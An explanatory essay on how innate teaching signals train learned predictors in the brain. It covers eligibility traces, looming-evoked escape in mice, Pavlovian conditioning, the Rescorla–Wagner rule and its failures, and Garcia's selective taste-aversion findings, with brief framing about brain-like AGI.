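# Hardwired teaching signals and learned predictors in the brain, and what they suggest for brain-like AGI

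## How a fixed circuit can train a learned one

Animals have some innate responses and learn others. A rabbit blinks at a puff of air without any training, but it blinks at a tone only after the tone has repeatedly come just before a puff. Much of this learning seems to depend on two kinds of brain circuit. One, a *learned predictor*, has connections that change with experience so that its output comes to anticipate some other signal. The other, which the genome largely specifies, supplies the *teaching signal* that changes those connections. Researchers have studied such pairs since Pavlov's work in the 1890s. The pattern also interests some people in AI safety, because a hypothetical general AI that learned as the brain does ("brain-like AGI") would need teaching signals that somebody would have to choose.

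Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, explains the pattern with an example from golf. Someone shouts "Fore!", and half a second later a ball hits a bystander in the face. After enough repetitions, the bystander involuntarily flinches at the shout, before the ball lands. The predictor's inputs, called *context signals*, include the sound of the word, the sight of the fairway and much other brain activity. Its *output* is the command to flinch. The blow triggers the teaching signal, which indicates in hindsight that a flinch would have been right just before. In conditioning experiments, the blow is called an *unconditioned stimulus* (US), an event that produces a response without training. The shout is a *conditioned stimulus* (CS), a neutral cue that comes to produce a response after being paired with a US.

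The brain already has a circuit that detects blows and could command a flinch by itself, but that circuit acts too late. Byrnes's 2020 essay *Supervised learning of outputs in the brain* gives timing as the main reason for pairing such a circuit with a learned predictor. It is trivial to work out afterward that one should have flinched, but flinching in time requires predicting the future from signs as varied as a shouted warning or a child aiming a toy gun, and no genome could list them all.

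### A rule for the synapse

Suppose one neuron commands the flinch and receives thousands of context signals through synapses of adjustable strength. Byrnes's toy rule strengthens the synapses of inputs that are disproportionately likely to fire about 0.3 seconds before the blow. The likelihood must be disproportionate because an input that fires all day will also fire before every blow. If a neuron that responds to the shout fires shortly before 80 per cent of blows but in only 1 per cent of all moments, the ratio of those two rates is 80. A neuron that responds to grass may fire before every blow, but if it also fires in half of all moments, its ratio is 2 and it should get little weight.

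A synapse cannot keep such statistics in a table. It can do something close to it with a *three-factor rule*, which Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, set out in two equations:

$$\frac{de_j}{dt} = \eta\, x_j\, g(y) - \frac{e_j}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{dw_j}{dt} = e_j\, M(t)$$

Here $x_j$ is the activity of context input $j$, and $g(y)$ is some function of the receiving neuron's state. When both are high together, the synapse acquires a temporary chemical flag, $e_j$, called an eligibility trace. The constant $\eta$ sets how fast the flag builds up, and $\tau$ sets how long it lasts. The synapse's strength, $w_j$, changes only if the teaching signal $M$, the third factor, arrives before the flag has faded. A positive $M$ strengthens the synapse and a negative $M$ weakens it.

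In the golf case, the shout raises a flag on its synapse. If $\tau$ is one second, about 61 per cent of the flag remains when the ball lands half a second later, so the synapse strengthens. An input that fired ten seconds earlier has almost no flag left, so its synapse barely changes. After many blows, the shout can drive the neuron on its own.

The toy version leaves out some difficulties. A flag that starts to fade at once gives most credit to inputs that fired just before the blow, which is too late to be useful. A circuit that must act 0.3 seconds ahead therefore needs a flag that peaks after a delay. The equation also requires some response in the flinch neuron at the moment of the shout, but before training the shout may produce none. Gerstner and colleagues observe that early theorists were often unclear about whether the input alone could set the flag. In some newer models, the receiving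 neuron needs only a raised voltage and does not have to fire.

For decades the flag was only a theoretical idea. The first direct measurements on the scale of seconds came in 2014, when Yagishita and colleagues paired artificial input with firing in striatal neurons for one second at a time and released dopamine at various delays. The synapses grew most when the dopamine began during the pairing. They still grew when it began one second after the end, but not when it came two seconds too early or four seconds too late. The range of 0.3 to 2 seconds in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) is compatible with these results if counted from the start of the pairing. In slices of cortex, another group found that noradrenaline could strengthen synapses up to five seconds after a pairing but not after ten. Synapses can therefore easily bridge a gap of half a second. But the experimenters supplied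 the third factor themselves, so the results don't show which circuits in a living animal use the rule or what $M$ stands for in each.

### Target, error and reward

A teaching signal can carry a *target* (what the output should have been), an *error* (the target minus the prediction), or a *reward* (a single score for how well things went). Suppose the output should have been a full flinch, which counts as 1, and the predictor produced 0.3. The target is 1, the error is +0.7, and the reward would be some low number.

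Byrnes treats the choice between target and error as an implementation detail, and in one sense it is, since a circuit with access to its own output can convert either into the other. But the two look very different in neural recordings. A neuron that carries the target responds to the hundredth blow as it did to the first, while one that carries the error stops responding once the predictor anticipates the blow, and may drop below its resting rate when an expected blow doesn't come. The error may not need its own neuron. In the scheme that *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* describes for the cortex, the same network holds the prediction and then, a moment later, the outcome, and the difference between the two states drives learning.

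A target or a signed error usually teaches faster than a reward. Suppose a protective movement uses ten muscles, each of which can pull too hard or too weakly. After a single blow, ten signed errors can correct all ten muscles. A single bad score would leave 1,024 possible combinations of "too hard" and "too weak", so the learner would have to vary its movements and compare scores, perhaps one muscle at a time. The advantage shrinks with fewer outputs. If there is only one yes-or-no output and the score is clear, learning that the choice was wrong also reveals the right one. The advantage disappears when no circuit has the answer. For example, a mathematician whose proof has failed receives no signal containing the correct next line and has to find it by trial and error.

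Teaching with targets also takes more wiring than teaching with a reward. It needs at least one dopamine neuron for each dimension of the output, according to the discussion under Byrnes's 2021 post *dopamine supervised learning in mammals and fruit flies*, while a reward can be a single broadcast signal. In the equations of Gerstner and colleagues, $M$ has no neuron index because chemicals such as dopamine reach many neurons at once. Anatomy is therefore a clue to what a teaching signal could be carrying. The usual reading of dopamine as "reward minus expected reward" can mislead here, because that quantity is a true error for a circuit that predicts reward but only a score for a circuit that selects movements, since it doesn't indicate which movement would have been better.

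Unlike a flinch, a successful duck prevents the blow. The target is therefore 0 although the output was 1, and the error of −1 weakens the synapses that made the bystander duck. Byrnes thinks the prediction was not wrong in this case, so his 2020 essay replaces "prediction" and "error" with "output" and "shoulda" (for "should have"). The new terms don't change the simple learning rule, under which the ducking response fades until another ball hits the bystander, unless near misses also trigger the teaching signal or the synapses weaken much more slowly than they strengthen.

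### A detector that needs no teacher

Evolution can also wire a detector for fast-approaching objects straight to the muscles, and mice have something close to this. In the looming test, which *An ethologically relevant paradigm to assess defensive response* credits to Yilmaz and Meister, a dark disc expands on a screen overhead like a diving hawk, and laboratory mice run for shelter or freeze. They can react within 250 milliseconds, from which *The neural circuits of innate fear* infers that the signal undergoes very little processing on the way. It passes mainly through the superior colliculus, a structure in the upper brainstem that turns signals from the eye into motor commands without going through the cortex.

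In *Overwriting an instinct*, Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) tested that independence with optogenetics. Chosen neurons are given a gene for a light-sensitive protein, so that light from an implanted optical fibre can switch them on or off. Experimenters can then test whether activity in those neurons is enough to produce a behaviour, or whether the behaviour fails without it. Silencing higher visual areas of the cortex did not change how often untrained mice fled.

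Byrnes argues that the detector could hardly be in the visual cortex, which on his account in *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026) learns its visual patterns from scratch. Some neurons there may come to respond to expanding dark shapes, but the genome cannot specify in advance which ones, so it cannot connect them to the legs. A learned predictor can use whatever patterns the rest of the brain has acquired, including the knowledge that a game of golf is in progress or that this particular cave has a low ceiling. The fixed detector can use only cues that recurred over many generations, but it works before the first blow, which makes it the only option when that blow would be fatal.

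In mice, the flight response to the disc is not fully developed at birth. Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, showed the disc to animals of different ages. At 16 days, shortly after their eyes open, 11 of 12 mice never fled, though some froze or startled. Mice fled on 18 per cent of trials at 21 days and on 66 per cent at 28 days. Mice that spent the fourth week of life in darkness fled on only 22 per cent of trials, against 54 per cent for controls, and another week in ordinary light did not help. Seeing the disc did help, as dark-reared mice that had already been through one test session fled on about 41 per cent of trials a week later. The youngest animals' reactions suggest that some detection was in place early, but the link from detection to flight matured later, partly through experience.

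Experience can also suppress the instinct to flee looming shadows. Falling leaves cast such shadows too, and a mouse that fled from every one would waste a lot of effort. Mederos and colleagues used a barrier to block mice from reaching their shelter while discs of rising contrast appeared harmlessly overhead. Once the barrier was gone, the mice rarely fled. Silencing the higher visual areas during this training prevented the learning, but silencing them afterwards had no effect, because the memory was by then stored in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, an inhibitory region that inhibits the colliculus. Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, had already shown that activating this region abolishes escape. In *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, mice that had come to ignore the disc quickly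 feared it again after it preceded a foot-shock, but activity in the colliculus did not recover. The renewed fear, unlike the original instinct, depended on the hippocampus, a structure central to memory.

### A short map of the brain

The *brainstem* joins the brain to the spinal cord and contains many reflex circuits, including the superior colliculus. The *inferior olive*, in the lower brainstem, is the source of the climbing fibres, which many researchers think carry teaching signals to the *cerebellum*, the densely folded structure at the back of the brain. The *hypothalamus*, a small region just above the brainstem, monitors and regulates hunger, thirst and body temperature. The *striatum*, deep in each half of the forebrain, receives processed information from the cortex and hippocampus, as well as dopamine, and helps select actions. The *amygdala*, nearby in the temporal lobe, helps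 produce fear and other whole-body reactions. According to a textbook passage that Byrnes quotes, the cerebellum handles conditioning of precisely timed protective movements of single body parts, such as the eyelid, while the amygdala handles conditioning of looser responses, such as a racing heart.

Byrnes sorts these parts into a Learning Subsystem (cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum and some others) and a mostly hardwired Steering Subsystem (hypothalamus and brainstem). *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, in Asterisk, describes a similar idea its author proposed in 2016, that evolution built many specific cost functions, each of which might train a different part of the cortex.

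### Three meanings of "hardwired"

The looming response shows how much the word "hardwired" can blur. It means here that the genome, and not the individual's experience, specifies something, and for a teaching signal that something might be any of three things. So the same questions apply to every system that follows:

- Is the *trigger* innate? A blow to the face sets off its signal in an animal that has never had one before.
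- Is the *wiring* innate? A signal from an irritated eye is useful for teaching only if it reaches the circuit that controls blinking, and Byrnes gives the genome the job of pairing them.
- Does the *meaning* stay fixed while the animal learns? Irritation of the eye calls for a blink at every age.

A teaching signal can have innate wiring and still depend on learning. Byrnes imagines an "accelerator", in which the cerebellum learns to send the slower cortex's commands sooner, using the cortex's own output as the teaching signal. The wiring for this signal could be entirely innate, but its trigger is whatever the cortex has learned to respond to. Its meaning also shifts as the cortex goes on learning, so the cerebellum always copies a slightly outdated version. In 2021 Byrnes came to think that ducking at a shout works this way: the amygdala first learns to trigger the duck, but its command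 usually comes too late to help, and the cerebellum then learns to issue that command earlier. If so, the blow that follows the shout trains the amygdala, and the amygdala's learned command trains the cerebellum.

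## From Pavlov's reflexes to the Rescorla–Wagner rule, 1897 to 1972

Ivan Pavlov came to the study of learning through digestion. In the 1890s he and his students in St Petersburg measured the juices that dogs secrete for different foods. He published the results as a book of lectures in 1897 and gave his Nobel lecture, *Physiology of Digestion*, in 1904. But the juices often began to flow before any food reached the dog's mouth. According to *Ivan Pavlov conditioned reflexes and experimental neuroses*, waving food in front of a dog was enough to start its gastric juice flowing, and by 1892 Pavlov was calling this a "psychic reflex" and attributing it to mental processes such as choosing. In 1896 his student Vulf'son found a similar effect in the salivary glands. Vulf'son's dogs produced thick saliva when they had plain meat in their mouths and watery saliva when they had something noxious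 there, such as meat covered in mustard. When he only teased them with meat, they produced thick saliva, so the early response already matched the response to the meat itself.

Pavlov later gave up the mental explanation, and in *Conditioned Reflexes* (1927) he treated innate and learned responses as two kinds of reflex. Food in the mouth makes a dog salivate within one or two seconds, and this *unconditioned* reflex needs no training. A *conditioned* reflex depends on the dog's own history. After one of his dogs had repeatedly heard a metronome just before receiving food, the sound alone drew eleven drops of saliva in 45 seconds. Dogs even have to learn what food looks like. The researcher Zitovich raised puppies on nothing but milk, and when they were a few months old, they did not salivate at the sight of bread or meat until they had eaten those foods several times.

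The puppies show fairly clearly which part of the system is innate and which is learned. The innate trigger is food touching the mouth and tongue, and everything else, including the sight and smell of food, is a context signal. Pavlov reported that dogs without cerebral hemispheres kept the reflex in the mouth but lost all the learned signals for it. Such a dog could starve surrounded by food, because it would eat only if food happened to touch its mouth.

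An innate reflex varies in strength as a teaching signal. Pavlov found that conditioned reflexes formed quickly in a hungry dog, but slowly or not at all in one that had just eaten. His colleague Eroféeva showed that one innate reflex can take over the trigger of another. She used a strong electric current on the skin as the signal for food. The dogs eventually stopped defending themselves against it and turned to where the food usually came from, licking their lips and salivating, with no appreciable change in pulse or breathing. This did not work when the current went through skin directly over bone. Pavlov concluded that the weaker reflex gives way to the stronger one. So training can override the innate meaning of a stimulus, at least within limits.

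### Why pairing is not enough

For Pavlov, the most essential condition for a new reflex was "a coincidence in time" between the neutral stimulus and the unconditioned one. He added that the neutral stimulus had to start first. Krestovnikov, another colleague, put acid in a dog's mouth and released the smell of vanilla 5 to 10 seconds later. After 427 repetitions, the vanilla still had no effect. When he reversed the order with a different smell, 20 repetitions were enough.

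Later psychologists mostly remembered the coincidence of the stimuli. In *Pavlovian Conditioning*, Robert Rescorla (1988) quotes textbooks published between 1966 and 1987 that describe conditioning as the result of repeatedly pairing two stimuli, and says "almost everything" is wrong with these descriptions. By then he had spent two decades collecting evidence against this view.

A cue that often occurs with shock still carries no information about it if shocks are just as common without the cue. Testing whether animals are sensitive to this requires the right comparison group, and Rescorla (1967), in *Pavlovian conditioning and its proper control procedures*, criticised the usual ones. For example, rats that hear a tone but receive no shocks may get used to it at a different rate from rats that also receive shocks.

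*Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS* (Rescorla, 1968) reports an experiment in which 24 rats first learned to press a lever for food. They then had five daily two-hour sessions without the lever, each with twelve two-minute tones. One group received twelve brief shocks per session at random moments, regardless of the tone. A second group had the same schedule, but Rescorla cancelled every shock that would have come outside a tone, which left about 2.4 per session. A third group received 2.4 shocks per session at random. When the rats had the lever again and the shocks had stopped, the tone sharply reduced pressing in the second group and hardly affected the other two, even though the first and second groups had experienced, on average, the same number of tone–shock pairings.

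His second experiment used 80 rats in ten groups, with different chances of shock during a two-minute tone and during two minutes without it. The rats feared the tone more when shocks were more likely during it, and less when shocks were more likely without it. When the two chances were equal, the rats showed little or no fear of the tone, however many shocks they received. One group had a 10 per cent chance of shock during the tone and none outside it, while another had a 40 per cent chance at all times. The first group feared the tone much more, although it received about 6 shocks during tones in the whole experiment and the second received about 24. The rats seem to have assigned credit much as Byrnes's toy rule for the flinch neuron does.

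At McMaster University in Canada, Leon Kamin found that pairing a cue with shock could fail to produce learning even when the cue reliably predicted the shock. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, also measured fear by how much a cue reduced rats' lever pressing for food. His suppression ratio divides the presses during the cue by the total during the cue and an equal period just before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the cue had no effect, and 0 means the rats stopped pressing. Kamin trained some rats with a noise followed by shock, then added a light to the noise, and finally tested the light alone.

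| Training before the test | Suppression ratio for the light |
|---|---|
| Noise and light together, 8 trials | 0.05 |
| Noise alone, 16 trials, then noise and light together, 8 trials | 0.45 |
| Noise alone, 24 trials | 0.44 |
| As in the second row, but with a stronger shock in the last 8 trials | 0.14 |

Eight pairings with shock made untrained rats fear the light. The same eight pairings produced almost no fear of the light in rats that already expected the shock from the noise, an effect called *blocking*. Blocking also occurred when Kamin trained the light first and then added the noise. It was only partial when he stopped the first stage early, before fear of the noise was complete.

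Kamin first proposed that the familiar noise occupied the animal's attention so fully that it did not notice the light, but his own data ruled this out. In 153 rats, the median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 the first time the light joined the noise, before the shock on that trial could teach them anything, so they had evidently noticed the light. He then suggested that a US causes learning only when it "surprises" the animal. The last row of the table fits this idea, because raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamps made it surprising again. A group that received 4 milliamps throughout still showed blocking, with a ratio of 0.36, so the increase in the shock mattered, rather than its strength.

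### The rule

Rescorla and Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, turned surprise into an equation. On each trial, the strength of a cue $X$ changes by

$$\Delta V_X = \alpha_X\,\beta\,(\lambda - \Sigma V)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $V_X$ is the *associative strength* of cue $X$, a single number for how strongly $X$ predicts the US. It can be negative. $\Delta V_X$ is its change on one trial.
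- $\alpha_X$, between 0 and 1, is the salience of the cue. A loud noise has a higher $\alpha$ than a faint one.
- $\beta$, also between 0 and 1, is a learning rate that depends on the US.
- $\lambda$ is the greatest associative strength that the US can support. It is higher for a strong shock than for a weak one, and it is 0 on a trial without a US.
- $\Sigma V$ is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on the trial.

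Earlier rules compared $\lambda$ with the strength of one cue at a time. Summing the strengths of all the cues present makes them compete, because whatever one cue already predicts can no longer strengthen the others.

The innate signal enters through $\lambda$, while $\Sigma V$, the output of the learned predictor, comes from experience. The equation does not explain why a shock has a $\lambda$ above zero and a click does not. The animal's innate circuits have to supply that difference. In the terms of the previous section, $\lambda$ is the target, $\lambda - \Sigma V$ is the prediction error, and the product $\beta(\lambda - \Sigma V)$ corresponds to $M$ in the three-factor rule. The equation describes behaviour and does not specify which neurons, if any, carry the target or the error. It also takes $\lambda$ as given, although Pavlov's observations of well-fed dogs suggest that the body's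 needs can change it.

Suppose $\alpha\beta = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1$. A new tone starts with strength 0, so on its first pairing with shock the error is 1 and the tone gains 0.2. On the second trial the error is 0.8 and the tone gains 0.16, which takes it to 0.36. The third trial takes it to 0.488. After $n$ trials its strength is $1 - 0.8^n$, or about 0.89 after ten. Learning is fast at first and then slows, as it does in many real experiments.

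For blocking, suppose a light has already reached 1 when the tone is added. The sum is 1 and the error is 0, so the tone stays at 0 however many times the shock follows. If the light has had only three trials and stands at 0.488, the rule produces Kamin's partial block. Equally salient cues split the remaining 0.512, so the tone ends up at 0.256, compared with the 0.5 it would reach if both cues had started at 0. If the experimenter instead strengthens the shock so that $\lambda$ rises to 2, the fully trained light predicts only half of it, and the tone gains 0.2 on the next trial.

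Rescorla's contingency results follow once the chamber itself counts as a cue that is always present. Let $p_1$ be the chance of shock in a period with the tone and $p_0$ the chance in an equal period without it, and assume for simplicity that $\beta$ is the same with and without shock. Learning settles down when the average error is zero in both kinds of period:

$$V_{\text{chamber}} = p_0\lambda, \qquad V_{\text{tone}} = (p_1 - p_0)\lambda$$

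If shocks are equally likely with the tone on or off, the chamber predicts all the shocks and the tone's strength ends at 0. If shocks come only when the tone is off, the tone's strength is negative, and it becomes a signal of safety. Rescorla had found this in dogs in 1966. One part of the explanation is hard to see in his rat data. Rats that had received more shocks should have been more afraid of the chamber, but they pressed the lever as often as the others when the tone was off. All the rats had two sessions without shocks before the test, which may have removed this fear.

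Engineers already had almost the same equation. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published a method for adjusting the weights of an adaptive circuit:

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,\Big(d - \sum_j w_j x_j\Big)\,x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $w_i$ is its weight, $d$ is the desired output and $\eta$ is a learning rate. If each input is 1 when a cue is present and 0 when it is absent, and $d$ is $\lambda$, this is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with $\eta$ in place of $\alpha\beta$. Both rules perform *gradient descent*, which means each step changes the weights in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(\lambda - \Sigma V)^2$. The resemblance gives a reason to expect such a rule in an animal, because the rule finds good predictions using only local information and one shared error, but it is not evidence that the brain uses the rule.

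### Predictions that pairing would not suggest

If two cues have separately reached 1.0 and then appear together with a single US, their sum is 2 and the error is −1. Each cue loses 0.2 on the first trial, then 0.12 and then 0.072, falling towards 0.5. So a cue should weaken even though the usual US follows it every time. Blaisdell, Denniston and Miller (2001) list five studies that found this *overexpectation* effect and one that did not. Rescorla (2003), in *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning*, describes a later demonstration by Lattal and Nakajima, who separately paired a light and two sounds with food pellets. They then presented one of the sounds together with the light, followed by the same pellet as before. Afterwards, rats checked the food tray much less in response to that sound than to the other sound.

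Rescorla also got the same reward to strengthen one cue and weaken another. His pigeons learned that each of two visual signals meant immediate grain when it appeared alone and no grain when a noise accompanied it. He then switched to delayed grain, a weaker reward, and presented one signal alone and the other with the noise. If $\lambda$ for the delayed grain is 0.6, the signal that appears alone overpredicts it and drops from 1 to 0.92. The other signal's strength of 1 and the noise's −1 sum to 0, so the error is +0.6 and the signal rises to 1.12. In the final test, the pigeons did peck more at the signal that had appeared with the noise. A theory in which a reward simply strengthens whatever comes before it cannot easily explain either this result or overexpectation.

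### Where the rule fails

A cue that an animal has often met without consequences is harder to condition later. This effect is called *latent inhibition*, and under the rule it should not happen. During the early exposures, $V$ and $\lambda$ are both 0, so there is no error and nothing changes. The natural repair is to let $\alpha$ change with experience. Pearce and Hall (1980) proposed such a model, in which an animal stops learning about a cue whose consequences it already predicts well. They explained blocking the same way, as a loss of effectiveness in the cue rather than the US.

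Some of Kamin's own results favour that approach. He gave his blocked rats four more trials pairing the light alone with shock, and they learned a little faster than rats that had never seen the light (median ratios of 0.28 and 0.38). Rats that had seen the light with the noise only once did as well as those that had seen it eight times, so the blocked rats had apparently learned all they would about the light on the first trial with both cues. The Rescorla–Wagner rule allows no learning on that trial if the noise is already fully trained. A defender of the rule could answer that the unfamiliar light briefly weakened the rats' fear of the noise, as the rise from 0.02 to 0.15 suggests, and so left some error to drive learning. A later experiment found blocking after a single trial with both cues, which supports the rule against models in which a new cue needs at least one trial to lose its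 effectiveness.

Extinction is a more serious problem for the rule. When a cue appears repeatedly without the US, $\lambda$ is 0 and the rule drives $V$ from 1 to 0.8, 0.64 and eventually almost 0. The cue's $V$ is then almost the same as that of a cue that never predicted anything, yet animals still distinguish the two. Pavlov knew that an extinguished response comes back after a rest, and it can also return after a move to a different place or an unsignalled US. In one of the experiments that Rescorla describes, rats had 28 days of extinction, with eight unrewarded trials a day, until they responded no more to the extinguished signal than to one that had never predicted food. But when he combined each of these with a third, moderately trained signal, the extinguished one greatly increased responding and the other did not. Extinction seems to add new learning on top of the old, so withholding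 a teaching signal need not return a learned predictor to its original state.

The rule also doesn't represent time within a trial. It treats a cue as either present or absent for the whole trial, so it can't explain why vanilla after acid fails in 427 pairings when another smell before acid works within 20. Nor can it explain why the rats in Rescorla's 1968 experiments were most afraid at the start of the two-minute tone, even though a shock was equally likely at every moment. A related problem is that the rule makes the wrong prediction for chains of cues. Pigeons that have learned that a red square means food will also learn to peck at a signal for the red square, although no food follows on these trials. The rule predicts that the new signal should start to suppress pecking, because the trained square has a strength of 1 and the missing food therefore gives an error of −1. Temporal-difference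 learning, a later method that updates predictions from moment to moment, deals with both problems.

Two further assumptions have turned out to be too simple. Because $\alpha$ depends only on the cue and $\beta$ only on the US, the rule cannot make a particular cue easy to connect with one US and hard to connect with another, as happens when rats readily link a taste, but not a sound, with illness. The rule also uses one shared error for all the cues on a trial, so the associative strengths of two equally salient cues should always change by the same amount. Rescorla later reported evidence against this, which he called "potentially quite damaging".

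### Fifteen failures to find blocking

Kamin described blocking as robust and easy to reproduce. In 2016 Maes and colleagues reported that they had failed to find it in fifteen experiments with rats and mice, using both shock and food. They suggested that journals' preference for positive results had made the effect look more reliable than it was. In *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect* (2022), Seraganian describes the dispute that followed and sides with Kamin.

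The main reply came from Fabian Soto. In ten of the experiments, the trained cue and the added cue were both sounds, and an animal that has learned to fear one sound may also fear another without learning anything new about it. In three others, even the control animals showed almost no response to the added cue, so there was nothing to block. Maes and colleagues answered that their results stayed negative without those three experiments, and that previous studies did not support the worry about similar sounds. Seraganian mentions that pigeons have shown blocking with two visual cues. He adds that the team averaged over as many as ten test trials without a US, whereas Kamin had used only the first, and that fear fades in both groups over these trials, which shrinks any difference between them.

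Two experiments remain after Soto's two objections. In one, a light came first and a pulsing tone was added later, and both groups stopped pressing almost completely when they heard the tone. Seraganian thinks the tone dominated learning because it was so much more noticeable than the light. That may well be true, but it doesn't reconcile the result with the rule. If the light was fully trained, the error was zero, and even a very noticeable tone should have gained nothing. Seraganian also suggests that fear of a flashing light may have spread to the pulsing tone. This would fit the rule better, but it could apply to only half of the trained animals.

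The objections explain many of the failures, but the critics raised them after seeing the results, and earlier studies had reported blocking with versions of the same procedures. Blocking probably occurs, but less dependably than Kamin thought, and researchers cannot yet specify in advance all the conditions it needs. The effect can also be small. In the first experiment of *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* (2023), 200 people judged which cues would lead to an allergy, and blocking shifted their answers by only 0.15 standard deviations.

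Most researchers have kept both the blocking effect and the Rescorla–Wagner rule. *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence* (2021) includes the fifteen failures among the replication problems of basic learning research. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* still presents blocking as an established phenomenon and illustrates it with a squirrel that ignores a tree's smell because it already knows the tree by its shape. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, found applications of the rule in fields as distant as social psychology and colour vision. Rescorla himself called it "primitive, but still serviceable" and conceded that it was demonstrably wrong in many ways. The textbook chapter *Learning to predict* still bases its account of conditioning on gradient-based error correction, but extends the method to track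 how uncertain each prediction is.

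## Taste aversion, meal anticipation and drug tolerance, 1955 to 1991

The Rescorla–Wagner rule lets any cue become a signal for any unconditioned stimulus. When Rescorla and Wagner published it, radiation research had already produced evidence that animals don't learn this way. In the 1950s John Garcia and his colleagues were studying the effects of low doses of radiation on rats. They found very few, but the rats did drink less in the radiation chamber than in their home cages. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, traces this to the bottles, which were plastic in the chamber and glass in the cages, so the rats might have been avoiding a faint taste from the plastic. When the group added saccharin to the chamber's water, drinking dropped sharply.

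Most psychologists who studied learning at the time assumed that the same laws applied to every cue and every outcome. If so, they could discover all of those laws by studying rats pressing levers or pigeons pecking keys. Garcia's radiation work led to a direct test of that assumption.

### Bright-noisy water

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when licked. They then made some rats ill with radiation or lithium and shocked the feet of others. After several pairings, they tested the cues separately, using flavoured water without the light and noise, and unflavoured "bright-noisy" water with them. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavoured water much more than the bright-noisy water, while the shocked rats did the opposite.

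The reversal rules out two simple explanations. If taste had just been the more noticeable cue, the animals should have learned to avoid it more than the light and noise when shock followed too. If illness had just been the stronger US, it should have trained the light and noise better than shock did. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can't produce the reversal, since it gives each cue the same salience whichever US follows.

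Several journals rejected the paper. In *Tilting at the paper mills of academe*, Garcia (1981) recalled that some reviewers wanted fewer treatments and others wanted more, and that one complained that the researchers did not know how X-rays reinforced behaviour, although nobody knew how shock did either. The group repeated the experiment with hungry rats, using the size and taste of food pellets as cues. The rats learned to avoid pellets of a particular size after shock and pellets with a particular taste after illness.

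A more serious problem was that neither experiment had a control group. Illness might make a rat wary of any unusual taste for a while, and shock might make it jumpy about lights and noises, without the rat connecting a particular cue with an outcome. Michael Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but are brief. Rats avoided an unfamiliar light or noise immediately after a shock, but not five minutes after it. Lithium made them wary of saccharin 35 minutes later, but not six hours later.

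Miller and Domjan then gave every trained rat both shock and illness, a day apart. On the first day, a rat licked a spout that produced either a flash or a sweet taste, and then received either shock or lithium to make it ill. On the second day, it received the other treatment without the cue. When the cue returned on the sixth day, rats almost completely stopped drinking if a flash had preceded shock or a taste had preceded illness. Rats that had received a flash before illness or a taste before shock showed no sign of having learned the association. So the selectivity is real, and a single pairing is enough to produce it.

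The outcome also determined how the rats responded. In a later experiment by Miller, rats froze when they heard a noise that had preceded shock, but gaped, wiped their chins and shook their heads when given a taste that had preceded illness.

An adult rat has eaten many meals in which tastes, not sounds, came before feelings in the gut, so it could have learned to associate illness with tastes rather than sounds. To test this, Domjan's group used one-day-old pups, whose eyes and ears are still closed. The cues were saccharin in the mouth and a smooth cardboard floor. Lithium produced an aversion to the saccharin but not to the cardboard, and shock did the reverse. Experience in the womb could still explain this selectivity, but Domjan reasonably considers a genetic basis more plausible.

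So the genome seems to constrain which context signals a given teaching signal can train. The constraint is not absolute, since rats can learn under other conditions to avoid a taste paired with shock. The evidence is also thinner than textbooks suggest. Of about 3,000 reports on taste aversion, fewer than a dozen, by Domjan's count, include the full comparison of two kinds of cue and two outcomes. We also can't tell from behaviour how the genome imposes the constraint. The illness signal might reach only predictors that receive tastes and few sounds, or it might reach a predictor that receives all kinds of input but whose synapses for taste change more readily.

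Keller and Marian Breland had found exceptions to the general laws of conditioning before Garcia, and described them in 1961 in raccoons, chickens and other animals they trained for amusement parks. Critics could attribute those exceptions to the unusual species, but Garcia found his in laboratory rats. By the early 1970s most of the field accepted that evolution constrains learning. A single error-correcting rule can still apply to different outcomes if its saliences depend on the US, but psychologists could no longer assume that results from whatever cue and outcome were convenient in the laboratory would hold for all the others.

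### Illness that comes hours later

Garcia's group also reported in 1966 that rats could learn an aversion when the illness came long after the taste. The following year, James Smith and David Roll tested how long the delay could be, in an experiment that Spector (2019) describes in *A Tribute to James C. Smith in Celebration of His 90th Birthday*. Rats that normally had water for 20 minutes a day were given a saccharin solution once instead. Different groups were then exposed once to X-rays after delays of between half an hour and 12 hours. Given a choice between saccharin and water for the next two days, they drank less saccharin than rats with a sham exposure, although the difference at 12 hours was only marginally significant. With sugar, the longest delay that worked was six hours. Radiation is not essential, since Green and Rachlin, in *Learned taste aversions in rats*, found an aversion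 in rats that were spun on a turntable starting as much as nine hours after they drank saccharin.

These delays are thousands of times longer than the few seconds that synaptic flags last in the striatum or cortex. For a flag to keep a tenth of its strength after six hours, its time constant $\tau$ would have to be about 2.6 hours. Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, cite several studies which indicate that learning does not require the taste to linger in the mouth or come back up from the stomach, either of which could explain the learning without such a long-lived flag.

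Revusky suggested in 1971 that selectivity explains why animals can learn taste aversions despite long delays. Animals see and hear things constantly, so in most experiments a delay lets other cues come between the intended cue and the US. Few tastes come between a meal and the illness that follows it. But aversions weaken with delay even when rats taste nothing in the meantime. Domjan's one-day-old pups are also a problem for this idea, because they were already selective but learned only if the lithium came immediately, not half an hour later.

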